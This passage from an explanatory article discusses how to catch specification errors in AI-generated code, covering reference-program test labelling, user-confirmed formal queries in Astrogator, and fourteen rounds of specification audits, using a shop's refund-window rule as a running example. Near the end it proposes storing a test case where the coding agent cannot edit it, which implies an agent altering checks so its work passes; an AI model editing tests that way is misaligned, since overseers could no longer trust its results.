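Using tests alone made results worse for Qwen, the weaker model. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not where, and Qwen apparently changed clauses that had been right. Splitting the request into requirements more than doubled its score.

The weak point is the source of the expected outputs. In these experiments, a language model wrote a reference program, and the system ran it to label the tests. If the reference program counts from the order date, the tests will require the same mistake, and every link in the table will still look correct. Clover couldn't detect this kind of shared mistake either. Having the shop's staff label the tests would avoid it.

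An explicit list of requirements also helps when the user changes the task. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) turns standard tasks into conversations in which the user withdraws or replaces some instructions. In a trial with 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of outdated instructions increased. On another test, keeping a separate record of the requirements still in force raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467. If the shop extends its limit to 60 days, a contract linked to its requirements shows which clause has to change.

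### Asking the user to confirm

Another remedy is to have the person who knows the requirement check the specification. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for Ansible, a language that administrators use to set up computers. Astrogator expresses a request in a formal query language that reads almost like English. The user confirms that the query matches what they meant, and the verifier then checks a model's program against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%.

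A query that said "30 days after the order date" would give the shop a fair chance to spot the mistake. A missing detail is harder to notice than a wrong one. Councilman and colleagues give the example of a request to create a file, which doesn't say who should own the file or who may read it. In their notation, *U* is the set of programs that the user would accept and ⟦*s*⟧ is the set that satisfies the query *s*. They expect that

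$$[\![s]\!] \supseteq U$$

which means that every acceptable program passes, along with some unacceptable ones. This assumes that the query is an accurate translation of a good description. Drift breaks the assumption, as when Dafny rejected the one program that used the right date. The user's confirmation is supposed to prevent that, but the 83% and 92% measure the verifier and not how often people notice a wrong query.

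The method also needs a query language for each field. Ansible suits it because requests to install a package or edit a file use a limited vocabulary. Refund rules might suit it too, but an agent that writes many kinds of program would need many query languages.

### Fourteen audits before any code

The remaining remedy is to audit the specification repeatedly before writing the code. Abenhaïm (2026) reports one case in detail in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*. The software was a programming assistant with about 718,000 lines of code. Closing a panel stopped the AI request running inside it, and large parts of the system relied on the panel staying open. The task was to keep the request running after the panel closes and reconnect it when the user reopens the panel.

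An agent using OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol model wrote a specification. In each of 14 cycles, a fresh session compared the specification with the existing source code and corrected it. The cycles made about 85 corrections, and the number of files that the plan covered grew from 110 to 160. The corrections per cycle were

$$5,\ 5,\ 5,\ 4,\ 6,\ 10,\ 5,\ 5,\ 5,\ 11,\ 7,\ 9,\ 8,\ 0$$

The counts of 5 for cycles 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 are estimates, because a technical problem destroyed the records. The counts don't fall steadily. Cycle 13's was higher than cycle 1's, partly because the plan kept growing, and cycle 14's was zero. Abenhaïm froze the specification after that single clean cycle, but the code needed two clean audits in a row, which took 17 cycles and 116 corrections. The stricter rule seems wise, because the fifth code audit led to only two corrections and the eighth led to 13.

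Nobody ran the program until the audits were over. It then worked as specified, and no bugs appeared in about 30 further sessions of use. The work took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

This is one case without a comparison, and Abenhaïm's company sells the agent. The audits also produced no proof. They show that a model can find faults in its own specification for many rounds when it has an external reference, which is more than most self-review offers. But the reference was the existing code, so the audits mainly caught conflicts between the plan and the software. An audit of the refund contract against the shop's code would confirm that orders have an `ordered` field and find nothing wrong. If the code already used the order date, the audit might even replace the correct delivery date in a contract with the order date.

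Only evidence from the shop could expose this mistake, just as only plays of the real game would have revealed the missing chess rule. Records of refunds that staff approved would be enough if they included some of the affected returns. If deliveries take about a week, those are the returns made roughly 30 to 37 days after the order.

A single well-chosen test case takes less work. The shop could record, where the agent can't edit it, that an order placed 35 days ago and delivered 28 days ago still qualifies for a refund. The drifted contract would fail this test immediately, and so would any later revision that again counted the refund window from the order date.
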